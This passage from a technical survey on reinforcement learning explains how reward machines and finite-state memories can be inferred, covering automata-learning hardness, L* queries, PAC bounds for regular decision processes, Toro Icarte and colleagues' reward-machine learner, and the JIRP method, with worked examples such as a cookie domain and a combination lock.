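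The learner in the cryptographic result can request accepted and rejected examples separately. One accepted example would reveal the lock's code, but the cryptographic automata stay hard to infer however many examples of both kinds the learner has. The lock is hard because the learner lacks information, whereas the automata's examples contain the information in a form that no known algorithm can use in reasonable time. This result depends on the unproven assumption that the underlying cryptographic problems are hard.

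### Learning by asking questions

A learner that can ask questions has an easier task. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) studies several types of query, two of which are central to learning automata. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence and asks a teacher whether the target automaton accepts it (University of Oxford lecture notes, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*). In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a sequence on which it is wrong.

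Angluin's L* algorithm, also from 1987, uses both types of query to find the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the number of its states and the length of the longest counterexample. In the coffee task from the opening section, with rewards in place of acceptance, the learner asks for the reward after "desk" and gets 0, then asks about "coffee, desk" and gets 1. Adding "desk" to the empty history and to the history "coffee" gives different rewards, so the two histories must lead to different memory states. L* records such differences in a table and proposes a machine once every one-event extension of a known state appears to match a known state. Each counterexample reveals at least one missing state, so a target with *n* states needs at most *n* equivalence queries.

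Membership queries alone don't avoid the search for the lock's code, since each one tests a single code. One equivalence query reveals it, because when the learner proposes a machine that never gives a reward, the only possible counterexample is the code. Whoever answers that query must have searched for the code or already known it.

Kearns and Valiant point out that random examples can replace equivalence queries in Angluin's method. Together with their own theorem, this means that membership queries make the learner more powerful, under the same cryptographic assumptions. But *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, shows that under those assumptions no polynomial-time learner with membership queries can predict intersections of several automata. Designers may well want such tasks, for instance "obey all ten of these rules", where each rule needs a three-state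 memory. A single machine that tracks all ten may need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and the running time of L* is polynomial in that larger number.

In reinforcement learning, the agent can get the answer to a membership query from the environment if it can restart and carry out the chosen sequence. To ask about "coffee, desk", the corridor robot makes the six-step trip and reads the reward. This can take many attempts if an event in the sequence happens only by chance, and is impossible if the environment never produces the sequence. The agent can't get answers to equivalence queries from an ordinary environment. A designer might be able to answer them, although one who can confirm that a machine is right could perhaps have written it herself. But recognising a mistake is often easier than writing the rule, and a later section covers systems that use this.

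Random tests are the usual substitute. If a proposed machine passes about 300 of them, the learner can be 95% confident that the machine's error rate is below 1%. But that rate applies only to the kind of behaviour the tests sampled. For the lock, the machine that never gives a reward has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, and an agent that relies on it has no incentive to look for the code. The opposite error is worse for anyone trying to specify a task. A learned reward could be correct for nearly all random behaviour and still be positive for some rare sequence that the designer would reject. Training on that reward would then steer the agent towards the sequence.

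### Regular decision processes

The automata results treat inferring the memory separately from acting. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) treats them together. In a regular decision process (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2019), the next observation and the reward can both depend on the whole history, but only through the state of a finite automaton. With a reward machine, only the reward depends on the history in this way.

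The example is a grid with two rows and *m* columns that the agent crosses repeatedly. An enemy guards each column, and the agent earns 1 each time it avoids an enemy. The enemy in column *i* is in the top cell with one of two probabilities, which swap each time the agent hits an enemy. The automaton has 2*m* states, which record the column and one bit for the current set of probabilities. The reward needs no memory here, because the observation shows whether the agent hit an enemy, but the agent can use the bit to predict where enemies will be.

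The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, and ends each episode with a small fixed probability per step.
2. An automaton learner treats the episodes as strings from an unknown probabilistic automaton. It starts from the empty history and adds candidate states one step further on. If a candidate's futures look statistically like those of an existing state, it merges the two. If they differ clearly, it keeps the candidate as a new state.
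3. The algorithm turns the learned automaton into an ordinary Markov decision process over memory states, and computes a good policy for it with value iteration, a standard planning method.
4. To act, the agent updates its memory state with the learned automaton and follows the policy for that state.

The guarantee is of the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) type: with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy comes within ε of the best achievable value. If the learner knows an upper bound *n* on the number of memory states, the expected number of actions is at most of the order

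(|*A*| *n* |Σ| / (ρη)) · (1/μ² + *n*² |Σ|² |*A*|² *R*² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |Σ| the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward, and *R* the largest reward. The remaining three quantities describe the memory:

- Reachability, ρ, is the smallest probability with which random actions reach any given memory state within *n* steps.
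- Distinguishability, μ, measures how different the futures of two memory states look under random actions. For any two distinct states, some continuation has probabilities that differ by at least about μ.
- The degree of determinism, η, is the smallest non-zero probability of any observation.

In the enemy grid, suppose the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in every column. Then μ is 0.1 and 1/μ² is 100. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, μ is 0.01 and 1/μ² is 10,000. But the bit is also less useful in the second case, since an agent that knows the bit avoids an enemy with probability 0.51, compared with 0.5 for an agent that guesses. So memory states that are hard to tell apart may not matter much when their difference appears in the next observation. This doesn't apply to the lock, because its states differ only in a reward many steps away, and that reward is the agent's only goal.

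Calculating the three quantities for the lock shows what the bound does and doesn't guarantee. Ronca and De Giacomo's histories contain observations but not actions, so in this example the hidden lock's observation repeats the agent's last choice, which the agent already knows.

| Quantity | Hidden lock | Lock with visible progress |
|---|---|---|
| Memory states *n* | 21 | 21 |
| Degree of determinism η | 1 | 1 |
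| Reachability ρ | 2⁻¹⁹ | 2⁻¹⁹ |
| Distinguishability μ | 2⁻²⁰ | 1/2 |
| 1/(ρμ²) | about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | about 2.1 million |

The bound is polynomial in 1/ρ and 1/μ, but in the hidden lock both are exponential in the length of the code. It is also loose, because trying every code takes at most about 21 million actions. When *n* is unknown, the general bound raises most of its terms to the fifth power and includes (1 − γ)⁻³⁰, which is 10³⁰ at γ = 0.9. We can use the theorem to see which properties of a task make learning feasible, but not to plan a training budget.

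### Which quantities a learner can't avoid

Ronca and De Giacomo also prove lower bounds. If learning noisy parity functions is hard, as cryptographers commonly assume, any polynomial guarantee of this kind must depend on every parameter in Ronca and De Giacomo's. This doesn't show that the exponents in their bound are the best possible.

The proof for distinguishability uses an environment that shows *m* random bits. The agent must guess whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones, and afterwards sees an answer that is sometimes wrong. An automaton with roughly 2*m* states tracks the running parity. As the proof is written, the reward reveals the exact parity, so the agent could recover the subset with ordinary linear algebra. The argument works only if the reward follows the noisy answer instead.

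With that repair, the example shows that a learner can have enough data to identify the subset but no known practical way to find it. For 20 bits and an error rate of 10%, 83 episodes are enough to identify the subset with 99% probability, provided the learner compares all 1,048,576 candidates. Such a search is feasible for 20 bits but not for 200, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem.

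The proof for reachability uses a chain of n steps, each of which either advances or ends the run with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. Two versions of the environment differ only in which action earns a reward at the far end. The agent can tell them apart only by getting there, which happens in roughly one of 2ⁿ episodes. This argument relies on the paper's requirement that a policy be nearly optimal after every history, including those that almost never occur. A wrong choice at the end of a long chain barely lowers the expected total reward from the start, so a policy judged only by that total could choose wrongly there and still be nearly optimal.

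### Using a partial memory to explore

In the lock with visible progress, each new memory state is easy to recognise, but random actions seldom reach the later ones. Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, address this by using the automaton before it is complete. While the history maps to a state the learner has confirmed, a standard algorithm, RMax, chooses the actions. It either finds a nearly optimal policy within the known states or leads the agent to an unconfirmed one. From there the agent acts at random, and the automaton learner uses the episode to decide whether to merge the new state or keep it. Such an agent could go straight to the furthest known position in the visible lock and explore from there, but it would still struggle to tell the states apart in the hidden lock.

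Their guarantee covers any process with a Markov abstraction, which maps histories to finitely many states so that histories in the same state have the same probabilities for the next observation and reward. This includes partially observable problems in which the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The tiger problem from the opening section doesn't meet that condition, because an agent that keeps listening can reach ever more extreme beliefs. A small counter is still enough for the best policy there.

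The method outperformed purely random exploration on a bandit task (a choice among several levers with unknown rewards) in which a failed choice sends the agent back to the start. It also handled an enemy corridor of up to 64 columns. It did poorly overall on four tasks from earlier work by Abadi and Brafman, needing many episodes and failing to converge in the harder versions of two of them. In one of the four tasks, Cheat MAB, a particular sequence of levers unlocks the maximum reward for the rest of the episode. Ronca and colleagues attribute the poor results to low distinguishability. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the experiments compared different tasks and didn't vary distinguishability on its own. Ronca and colleagues also report that their algorithm failed to converge on the tasks Toro Icarte and colleagues used in 2019 to test learned reward machines, and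 that the 2019 method failed on their own tasks.

### When no amount of data is enough

These guarantees assume that the agent can explore. A learner with a fixed set of records depends on the policy that produced them. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, ask when such records can separate two candidate models at all. They compare two complete explanations of the data, whereas the earlier work on distinguishability compares two memory states within one process.

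The proofs start from the fact that if two models assign the same probability to every history the policy can produce, no amount of data changes the odds between them, because the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule. For example, if the corridor robot always walks straight to the desk, the rules "coffee, then desk earns 1" and "nothing ever earns anything" fit equally well after one walk or a million.

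Murjani and Patel show with a counterexample that visiting every memory state does not solve this. The example has two actions, *wait* and *run*, and two possible models. In one model, the first observation is a cue, left or right, and *run* later reveals the same cue. In the other, every observation is a coin toss. A policy that always waits reaches both cue states, each with probability 1/2, but never takes *run*, the only action that would distinguish the models. They checked this example and the frozen odds in Lean 4, a computer proof checker.

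Their main theorem gives the exact condition under which the data can separate the two models. When both automata run side by side on the same history, the data can separate them if and only if the policy has a positive probability of reaching a pair of states, and then taking an action, for which the models predict different observations. If the actions available to the policy don't depend on the history, a search over pairs of states can check this condition in time proportional to the number of pairs times the numbers of actions and observations. If the policy has missed an experiment that would separate the models, running the search with additional actions allowed identifies it. The procedure agreed with brute-force enumeration on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried.

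They apply the test to a guarantee that Cipollone and colleagues published in 2023 for learning regular decision processes from fixed data. The guarantee requires the policy that generated the data to have positive distinguishability. This requirement fails in three of the four small environments they test. In the fourth it holds trivially, because the policy never reaches two different states at the same step. They chose the environments and policies themselves, so the count doesn't estimate how often real data sets fail the requirement.

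A positive answer can also have little practical value. Random attempts at the hidden lock can in principle separate any two codes, but after 1,000 different failures the remaining 1,047,576 codes are still equally likely. Murjani and Patel find the same pattern in corridors where the decisive experiment is *d* steps away, because random exploration performs it with probability about 2⁻ᵈ. At depth 8, five random runs shifted the odds between the models by a factor of about 1.15 on average, compared with about 1,000 for five runs of the designed experiment. In the four small environments, where the experiment is at most four steps away, designed exploration was no better than random.

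The procedure needs someone to supply both candidate models. It is still an open question whether a data set singles out one machine from a large class.

### Choosing a state by its cost

Marcus Hutter's feature reinforcement learning, from 2009, lets the agent propose its own states and gives it a criterion for choosing among them. Ronca and colleagues credit him with the idea of learning a map from histories to states. For each candidate map, the agent rewrites its history as a sequence of states and computes two code lengths: the number of bits needed to encode the states given the actions, and the number needed to encode the rewards given the states and actions. It chooses the map with the smallest total. A map with too few states makes the rewards look random, so they take more bits to encode, while one with too many states increases the bits needed for the state sequence. The agent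 doesn't have to encode the raw observations, so it can drop details that are irrelevant to reward.

The criterion can rank candidate memories only by the data the agent has collected. Before the first success at the hidden lock, every reward is 0, so a map with a single state encodes both sequences in almost no bits and no larger memory can do noticeably better. The agent also has to search a huge set of maps. Ronca and colleagues note that Hutter's algorithm only considers maps that depend on a limited window of recent history. A window of 20 binary choices has 1,048,576 possible contents, whereas the reward machine for the lock has only 21 states.

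### Worst cases and typical tasks

The hardness theorems show that, under their various assumptions, no fast algorithm works for every data set or every automaton. They don't imply that the memories people want are hard to find. Nobody would deliberately choose a reward that encodes RSA decryption, for example. A machine with two memory states, three possible labels and rewards of 0 or 1 has 2⁶ possible transition tables and 2⁶ possible reward tables, so a computer can check all 4,096 combinations against the coffee robot's data almost instantly. NP-completeness doesn't matter at that size. With ten states and five labels, there are 10⁵⁰ possible transition tables alone, so a learner needs a method that exploits some regularity in the task.

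Locks are a more realistic worry. A designer who rewards only finished work, because it is easy to check, can accidentally create one. Adding a progress signal can remove most of the difficulty, as in the visible lock, but the designer must then know which intermediate steps count as progress, which is much of what the learner was supposed to infer.

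## Learning a reward machine from the agent's own experience

The hardness theorems don't settle how well a learner can do on tasks of modest size. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) presents a learner that searches an agent's own traces for a reward machine and then gives the machine's current state to the agent as memory. A longer study that Toro Icarte and colleagues posted in 2021 adds new search methods and reports better results. All their environments are partially observable.

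### Three machines for the cookie domain

Their running example is the cookie domain from the opening section, in which the agent sees only its current room. It presses a button in an orange room, then looks for a cookie that appears in either a blue or a green room. A hallway connects all three. The agent moves one cell at a time, and each move has a 5% chance of failing. After eating the cookie, it can press the button again. If it presses the button while a cookie is still uneaten, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random.

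The designer supplies detectors for seven events. Four identify the hallway and the three rooms. The other three detect whether a cookie is in view, whether the agent has just pressed the button, and whether it has just eaten a cookie.

The opening section described a one-state reward machine for this task, which stores nothing, and a four-state machine, which tracks what the agent knows about the cookie. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare them with a third machine that outputs the same rewards. Its three states are "press the button", "look in the blue room" and "look in the green room", and it moves to the last one when the agent finds the blue room empty.

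Methods for learning finite-state machines usually look for the smallest machine that reproduces the observed outputs. Here that machine has one state, because the detector for eating a cookie already determines the reward. One state fits every trace the agent could record, so more data can't correct the choice. In the coffee corridor, by contrast, one successful delivery and one arrival at the desk without coffee are enough to rule out a one-state machine.

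Counting each visit from the hallway to a room as one trip gives a rough measure of how much memory helps. Suppose the agent always presses the button in the orange room and eats any cookie it finds. Without memory, it has to choose its next room with the same probabilities every time. The best probabilities are 0.41 for the orange room and 0.29 for each of the others, and the agent then needs 5.8 trips per cookie on average. With the three-state or the four-state machine, it needs an average of 2.5: one to press the button, one to the blue room, and half the time another to the green room.

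The method in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* always infers the smallest reward machine consistent with the rewards so far. Toro Icarte and colleagues consider this sensible when the agent can observe the full state, because then only the rewards depend on the past.

A more direct criterion is to choose the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. The three-state and four-state machines both pass this test. But to compare candidate machines, the learner would have to work out an optimal policy for each one, which Toro Icarte and colleagues think would take too much computation to be practical.

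They choose a third criterion: how well the machine's state helps predict what the agent will observe next. Only the four-state machine does this as well as possible. The three-state machine has no separate state for "the cookie is in the blue room". If the agent looks in the green room first and finds it empty, the machine stays in the state "look in the blue room", as if the agent hadn't looked anywhere. This makes the predictions worse, but it loses no reward, because a good policy for this machine never looks in the green room first.

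### Perfect reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect if its state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the next observation and reward. Write *o*ₜ for the observation at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the action, *r*ₜ for the reward and *x*ₜ for the machine's state. The machine is perfect, for a given labelling function *L*, if

Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *o*₀, *a*₀, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

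for every trace that any policy can generate. The machine starts in *x*₀ = *u*₀ and updates by *x*ₜ = δᵤ(*x*ₜ₋₁, *L*(*o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)). The condition makes the pair (observation, memory state) Markov.

Their Theorem 4 shows that a perfect reward machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The proof builds a machine with one memory state for each belief state and one event for each combination of action and observation, so the machine can perform the belief update. The cookie domain meets the condition because the agent always sees its own position and can hold only four different beliefs about the cookie. The tiger problem doesn't meet it, as the previous section explained.

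The machine in the proof can be larger than necessary. In the cookie domain, it would have a separate state for every combination of the agent's position and its belief about the cookie, although four states are enough. The proof also defines its own events, so the 2019 paper guarantees a perfect machine only "with respect to some labelling function". If a designer has already chosen seven detectors, there may be no perfect machine that uses them.

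By Theorem 5, if the agent has a perfect machine, any policy that is optimal over pairs of observation and memory state is also optimal for the original problem. The pairs predict observations and rewards as well as the full history does, so a policy with access to the history can't do better. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find such a policy, and it gives no bound on the loss from a nearly perfect machine. A machine can also support an optimal policy without being perfect, as the three-state machine does.

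### The training objective

One could search for a perfect machine directly by fitting a model of the next observation and reward for each candidate, then comparing the models' accuracy. This takes a lot of computation when the observations are images, so Toro Icarte and colleagues predict only the next label, which is the set of events that the detectors report. They also record only which labels can occur, not how often each one does.

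For a memory state *u* and a current label σ, let *N*(*u*, σ) be the set of labels that come next somewhere in the traces. The learner looks for a machine with at most *u*ₘₐₓ states that minimises

Σᵢ Σₜ log |*N*(*x*ᵢ,ₜ, σᵢ,ₜ)|,

where *i* runs over the traces and *t* over the steps in each. If *k* labels are possible and each receives probability 1/*k*, the log-likelihood of the one that occurs is −log *k*. Minimising the sum therefore maximises the likelihood of the data under these uniform predictions.

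In the cookie domain the machines differ only in what they predict from the hallway. Leave out repeated hallway labels, so that the next label always describes a room, and suppose the traces already contain every possible sequence of events. The agent may then enter the orange room, or find the blue or the green room with or without a cookie, which makes five labels. Memory can rule some of them out:

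| Situation in the hallway | One-state machine | Three-state machine | Four-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cookie exists | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Button pressed, no room checked | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blue room found empty | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Green room found empty | 5 | 5 | 3 |

In one episode, the agent leaves the hallway four times: to press the button, to look in the blue room, to look in the green room after finding the blue one empty, and to go back to the button after eating. With natural logarithms, the hallway steps score 4 log 5 = 6.44 under the one-state machine and 3 log 3 + log 5 = 4.91 under both the three-state and four-state machines. In a second episode, the agent looks in the green room first and finds the cookie in the blue room. The four-state machine's score is still 4.91, but the three-state machine's rises to 2 log 3 + 2 log 5 = 5.42. Over both episodes, the totals are 12.88 for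 the one-state machine, 10.32 for the three-state machine and 9.81 for the four-state machine, so the learner would choose the four-state machine, which has the lowest total.

Theorem 6 is meant to justify this objective. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that any perfect machine with at most *u*ₘₐₓ states minimises the objective in the limit as the number and length of the traces go to infinity. They assume that the policy collecting the traces takes every action with probability above some ε > 0, whatever the observation.

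As stated, the theorem needs a further assumption, because a perfect machine may rely on details of the observation that the label omits. Suppose a robot circles through three cells in a fixed order and sees which cell it is in, while the only detector fires in cell 3. A one-state machine is perfect, since the cell determines everything that follows. But the labels in cells 1 and 2 are both blank, and the label after a blank may be either another blank or the detector firing, so this machine incurs a penalty of log 2 twice per lap. A two-state machine can distinguish the two blanks and incurs no penalty. If the designer allows two states, the learner therefore selects a memory that the robot doesn't need. The proof works if the label reveals the whole observation.

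### What the objective can miss

Even where Theorem 6 holds, a machine can minimise the objective without being perfect. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a counterexample in which an external force pulls the agent down, so that an attempt to move up usually moves it down. There is a cookie above, and a button turns the force off or on, but the agent can't see which setting is active. A perfect machine needs only two states, one for each setting. The force changes only how likely each outcome is, and every event remains possible in both settings, so the two-state machine scores no better than a machine with one state. The learner may therefore never find the two-state machine.

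The objective also leaves out the rewards. The learner first chooses a machine, then fills in its outputs by averaging the rewards in the traces for each memory state and label. This does no harm in the cookie domain, where one of the detectors fires exactly when the agent earns a reward.

It would do harm in the coffee corridor. The robot can reach either the coffee machine or the desk next, whether or not it has coffee, so the two-state machine that the task needs scores exactly the same as a one-state machine. If a robot moves at random until it delivers a coffee, it reaches the desk three times on average, twice without coffee and once with it. The one-state machine would then output 1/3 for every arrival at the desk, and an agent trained on this output would have no reason to fetch coffee.

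A detector for the reward would fix this case. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the observation can always include the latest reward. If the label included it too, the robot's memory would help to predict whether the next arrival at the desk brings a reward, and the two-state machine would score better. Without such a detector, a machine chosen to fit the rewards can miss agent memory, as in the cookie domain, and one chosen to predict events can miss task memory.

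Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the choice by inferring two machines from the same traces. The reward machine predicts rewards, and what they call a transition machine predicts the next observation. In their example, the agent must pick up a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine has two states, which record only whether the agent has visited the toilet. The transition machine records whether the agent has the key, because that determines what happens when it tries the door.

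On a randomly generated grid of 25 by 25 cells, Wu and colleagues inferred a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, and a standard learner that used both reached the optimal policy. They normally add the transition machine's state to the traces before inferring the reward machine. When they skipped this step, the reward machine grew from two states to 15 with 10,000 traces, and to 218 with 1,000 traces, because it also had to account for the effects of hidden transitions. Their method so far handles only deterministic environments. They didn't compare it with the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues because, they argued, the speed and quality of a local search depend on its tuning.

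### The learning loop

The learner alternates between finding a machine and training a policy:

1. The agent acts at random for 200,000 steps and records its traces.
2. A search over reward machines returns the one with the lowest cost on those traces.
3. The agent trains a policy whose input is the current observation together with the machine's state. After each step, the machine reads the new label and updates its state.
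4. If the new label isn't in the set *N*(*u*, σ) for the previous memory state and label, the learner adds the current trace to its data and searches again.
5. If the search finds a different machine with a lower cost, the agent adopts it and trains a new policy from scratch. Otherwise it continues with the old machine and policy.

Suppose that during its random steps the agent never finds a cookie in the green room after an empty blue room. The first time it later finds one there, the label contradicts the machine's predictions and starts a new search. A change in how often known events occur doesn't contradict the predictions, so it never starts a search, and the loop can't correct the error in the example with the external force.

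The loop also depends on random behaviour to produce the important events. In the hidden lock from the previous section, 200,000 random steps amount to 10,000 attempts, which have about a 1% chance of including the code. *DeepSynth* (2019), which proposes a rival method, reports that several methods that infer reward machines, including the one described here, made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. It attributes this to the lack of any additional reward for exploring. The paper also criticises discarding the policy whenever the machine changes. The automaton in *DeepSynth* only grows, so the agent can keep the networks it has trained.

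### Searching for the machine

Nine labels can occur in the cookie domain, so a machine with ten states has 90 transitions. Each transition has ten possible destinations, which makes 10⁹⁰ candidate machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the work by shortening the traces and then merging those with the same beginning into a tree. They shorten a trace by deleting consecutive repetitions of a label, so a long walk through the hallway counts as one step. In the cookie domain, this reduces a million recorded steps to about 49,000.

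Deleting repetitions assumes that how long a label lasts doesn't matter. If the reward depended on waiting for exactly five steps, the shortened traces would no longer show it. The learned machine also has to run on unshortened experience, so they require any label that takes the machine into a state to keep it there when repeated.

They compare four search methods. Mixed integer linear programming and constraint programming are exact, so with enough time they find the best machine and prove that it is the best. Local search starts from a random machine, evaluates every neighbour (a machine that differs in one transition), and moves to the best one. It repeats this until no neighbour is better, then restarts from another random machine. Tabu search keeps a list of recently visited machines and moves to the best neighbour not on the list, even if it is worse than the current machine. With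 90 transitions and nine alternatives for each, local search and tabu search have to evaluate 810 neighbours at every step.

The comparison covers 120 instances: three environments, four data sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 experiences, five data sets of each size, and a limit of either five or ten states. Each method had ten minutes and 62 processor cores. The table shows how many of the 30 instances at each size each method solved with the lowest objective value of the four. Ties count for every method involved.

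| Experiences | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |

The exact methods do better on small data sets, but local search does better on large ones, even though it was a simple Python program and the exact methods used commercial solvers. The 2019 paper used tabu search, and Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in their later results to the switch to local search.

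A reward machine can have a low cost on a small data set without being a good one. Four states are enough for a perfect machine in the cookie domain, but with 1,000 experiences, raising the limit from five states to ten still cuts the lowest average cost from 12.6 to 6.5, because the extra states fit chance patterns in the data. With a million experiences, the same change barely lowers the cost, from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7.

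The 2019 paper also compares the machines that tabu search found with perfect machines that the researchers wrote by hand. On the same training data, most of the learned machines had objective values no higher than those of the handwritten ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that the search finds perfect machines in most runs. The comparison shows that the search usually succeeds in minimising the objective. It can't establish that the machines are perfect, because an imperfect machine can reach the same value, as in their example with the external force.

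### Results with a policy

The reinforcement-learning experiments use the cookie domain and two other environments with the same layout of three rooms and a hallway. In the symbol domain, the orange room displays one of three symbols and sometimes an arrow. The agent has to go to the matching symbol in the blue or the green room, and the arrow, if there is one, indicates which room. Reaching the right symbol gives a reward of 1, reaching a wrong one gives -1, and either ends the episode. In the 2-keys domain, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. The keys start both in the blue room, both in the green room, or one in each.

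All three tasks are hard for an agent without memory because the hallway looks the same each time the agent crosses it, but the right direction depends on what it saw in the rooms.

Toro Icarte and colleagues combined their learned machines with two ways of training a policy. The simpler one, DDQN, trains a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action, with the memory state as an additional input. The other, DQRM, trains a separate network for each memory state and shares experience among them. For instance, a walk from the hallway to the blue room is useful in several memory states, so it can update several networks. DQRM shares an experience with another state's network only if the experience's label is possible in that state under the learned machine. Seeing a cookie in the green room, for example, doesn't update the network for "there is no cookie".

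They compared these agents with four that had no reward machine. Three used the policy-learning algorithms A3C, ACER and PPO with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to summarise the history. The fourth, a plain DDQN agent, received its last ten observations. All four also received the event detectors' output, so the detectors alone can't explain the difference in results.

The agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, DQRM reached considerably better policies than DDQN with the same kind of learned machine. The four comparison agents beat random behaviour but made little progress in any of the environments. The comparison agents also have an advantage in the plots, because their curves show the best result of any run at each point (out of 5 runs for plain DDQN and 30 for the others), while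 the curves for the agents with learned machines show the median of 30 runs.

The experiments in the 2019 paper show that recurrent agents of that generation (A3C, ACER and PPO) failed to solve these problems within two to four million training steps, with the LSTM size and learning rate chosen at random for each of the 30 runs. This is a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that these agents can't solve the problems. A later section covers recurrent agents that do better on similar tasks.

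DQRM learned faster than DDQN but was less stable when the machines came from tabu search. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that a poor machine hurts DQRM more because it relies on the machine's structure to divide the task and share experience. DQRM's rule for sharing experience can also introduce errors. In the example with the external force, every experience is possible in both memory states, so DQRM would train the policy for "force off" on moves the agent made while the force was on.

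A perfect memory guarantees that a good policy exists over pairs of observation and memory state, but the agent still has to learn that policy. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave DDQN and DQRM the same handwritten, perfect seven-state machine for the 2-keys domain, so neither agent had to find a memory itself. During training, the DDQN agent spent a long time pushing against the second door without a key. After a million steps both agents could solve the task, DQRM in 83 moves and DDQN in 102, but both still walked in and out of rooms for no purpose before picking up the first key. These results come from one example run of each method, so the numbers are only illustrative.

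### Larger tasks and other environments

In the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), the first reviewer's main concern was whether the search could scale. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that the search takes less than 2.5 minutes on a million transitions, using 62 parallel workers. The number of neighbours at each step grows with the number of events, and they expect that checking every neighbour will sometimes be impractical. *DeepSynth* measured the 2019 method's running time on the same three environments and found that it rises linearly with trace length.

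*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) tested the method on a task its inventors hadn't chosen, collecting and combining materials in a small grid. The method took 347.5 seconds on average to learn a machine. The method from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, which looks for the smallest machine that fits the rewards, took 17.1 seconds and found one with four states. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* attributes the difference to the grid, where the agent can come across any event at any time. Memory of the task's progress then does little to predict the next event, and a learner that selects machines by prediction overfits the traces. The paper adds that selecting the smallest machine may generalise too far in environments where events do depend on each other. The cookie domain is such an environment, so the results there don't conflict with these.

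### What the designer still supplies

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe their reward machines as learned "instead of being specified by the user". The agent works out the memory states and the transitions between them, but the designer supplies the events, the detectors and the maximum number of states. The eight events in the 2-keys domain include "exactly one key is in this room" and "exactly two keys are in this room". A designer who chooses those events already knows that the number of keys in a room is worth remembering.

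The maximum number of states also matters. The handwritten machine for the 2-keys domain has seven states, so a limit of five excludes it. With a million experiences, the lowest average cost is 24,397 under that limit and 23,353 under a limit of ten. The symbol domain has nine possible clues, because each of its three symbols can appear with a left arrow, a right arrow or no arrow. A machine that records which clue the agent has seen, or that it has seen none yet, needs ten states, which is the limit in the reinforcement-learning experiments.

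The detectors also have to be reliable. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that it is unclear how to handle noisy detectors, and that finding suitable detectors for a new environment might be an obstacle to using the method. Later work tries to learn the detectors as well.

Suppose the designer of the cookie domain forgot the detector for the button. Histories that differ in an important way could then produce identical labels, as with the missing coffee detector in the opening section, so no perfect machine would exist. The search would still return the best-scoring machine it found, and the agent would train a policy with it. Once the traces contained every label that can follow each memory state, no event would contradict the machine's predictions, so the learner would have no sign that a detector was missing.

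## Learning a reward machine from rewards, queries or demonstrations

A learner that selects machines by how well they predict events can miss the memory the reward depends on, as it does in the coffee corridor. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by testing each machine against the rewards. The designer must still supply detectors for its algorithm, JIRP, but doesn't have to limit the number of memory states.

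### Rewards that contradict the machine

JIRP trains a policy with its current machine. After each episode, it runs the episode's labels through the machine and compares the outputs with the rewards the agent received. If they differ, JIRP stores the episode as a counterexample, looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in all stored counterexamples, and continues training with that machine.

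Suppose JIRP starts in the corridor with a one-state machine that always outputs 0. The successful walk 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 contradicts this machine because it ends with a reward of 1. The smallest machine that fits the walk still has one state and outputs 1 at the desk, so the agent learns to go straight there. It arrives without coffee and receives 0, which contradicts the new machine. A one-state machine can't fit both walks, because the agent received 1 at the label "desk" in the first and 0 in the second.

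The correct two-state machine fits both walks, but so does a machine that gives a reward of 1 at the desk after an even number of blank labels, whether or not the robot has visited the coffee cell. The successful walk contains four blanks and the direct walk contains one. This wrong rule is hard to refute because the robot always takes an even number of steps from cell 3 to cell 5, so the number of blanks is odd if it never enters the coffee cell and even if it enters once. The robot has to enter the coffee cell twice to contradict the rule, as in 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which has five blanks and gets a reward of 1. The wrong machine does no harm until then, because the shortest rewarded walk is the same under both rules.

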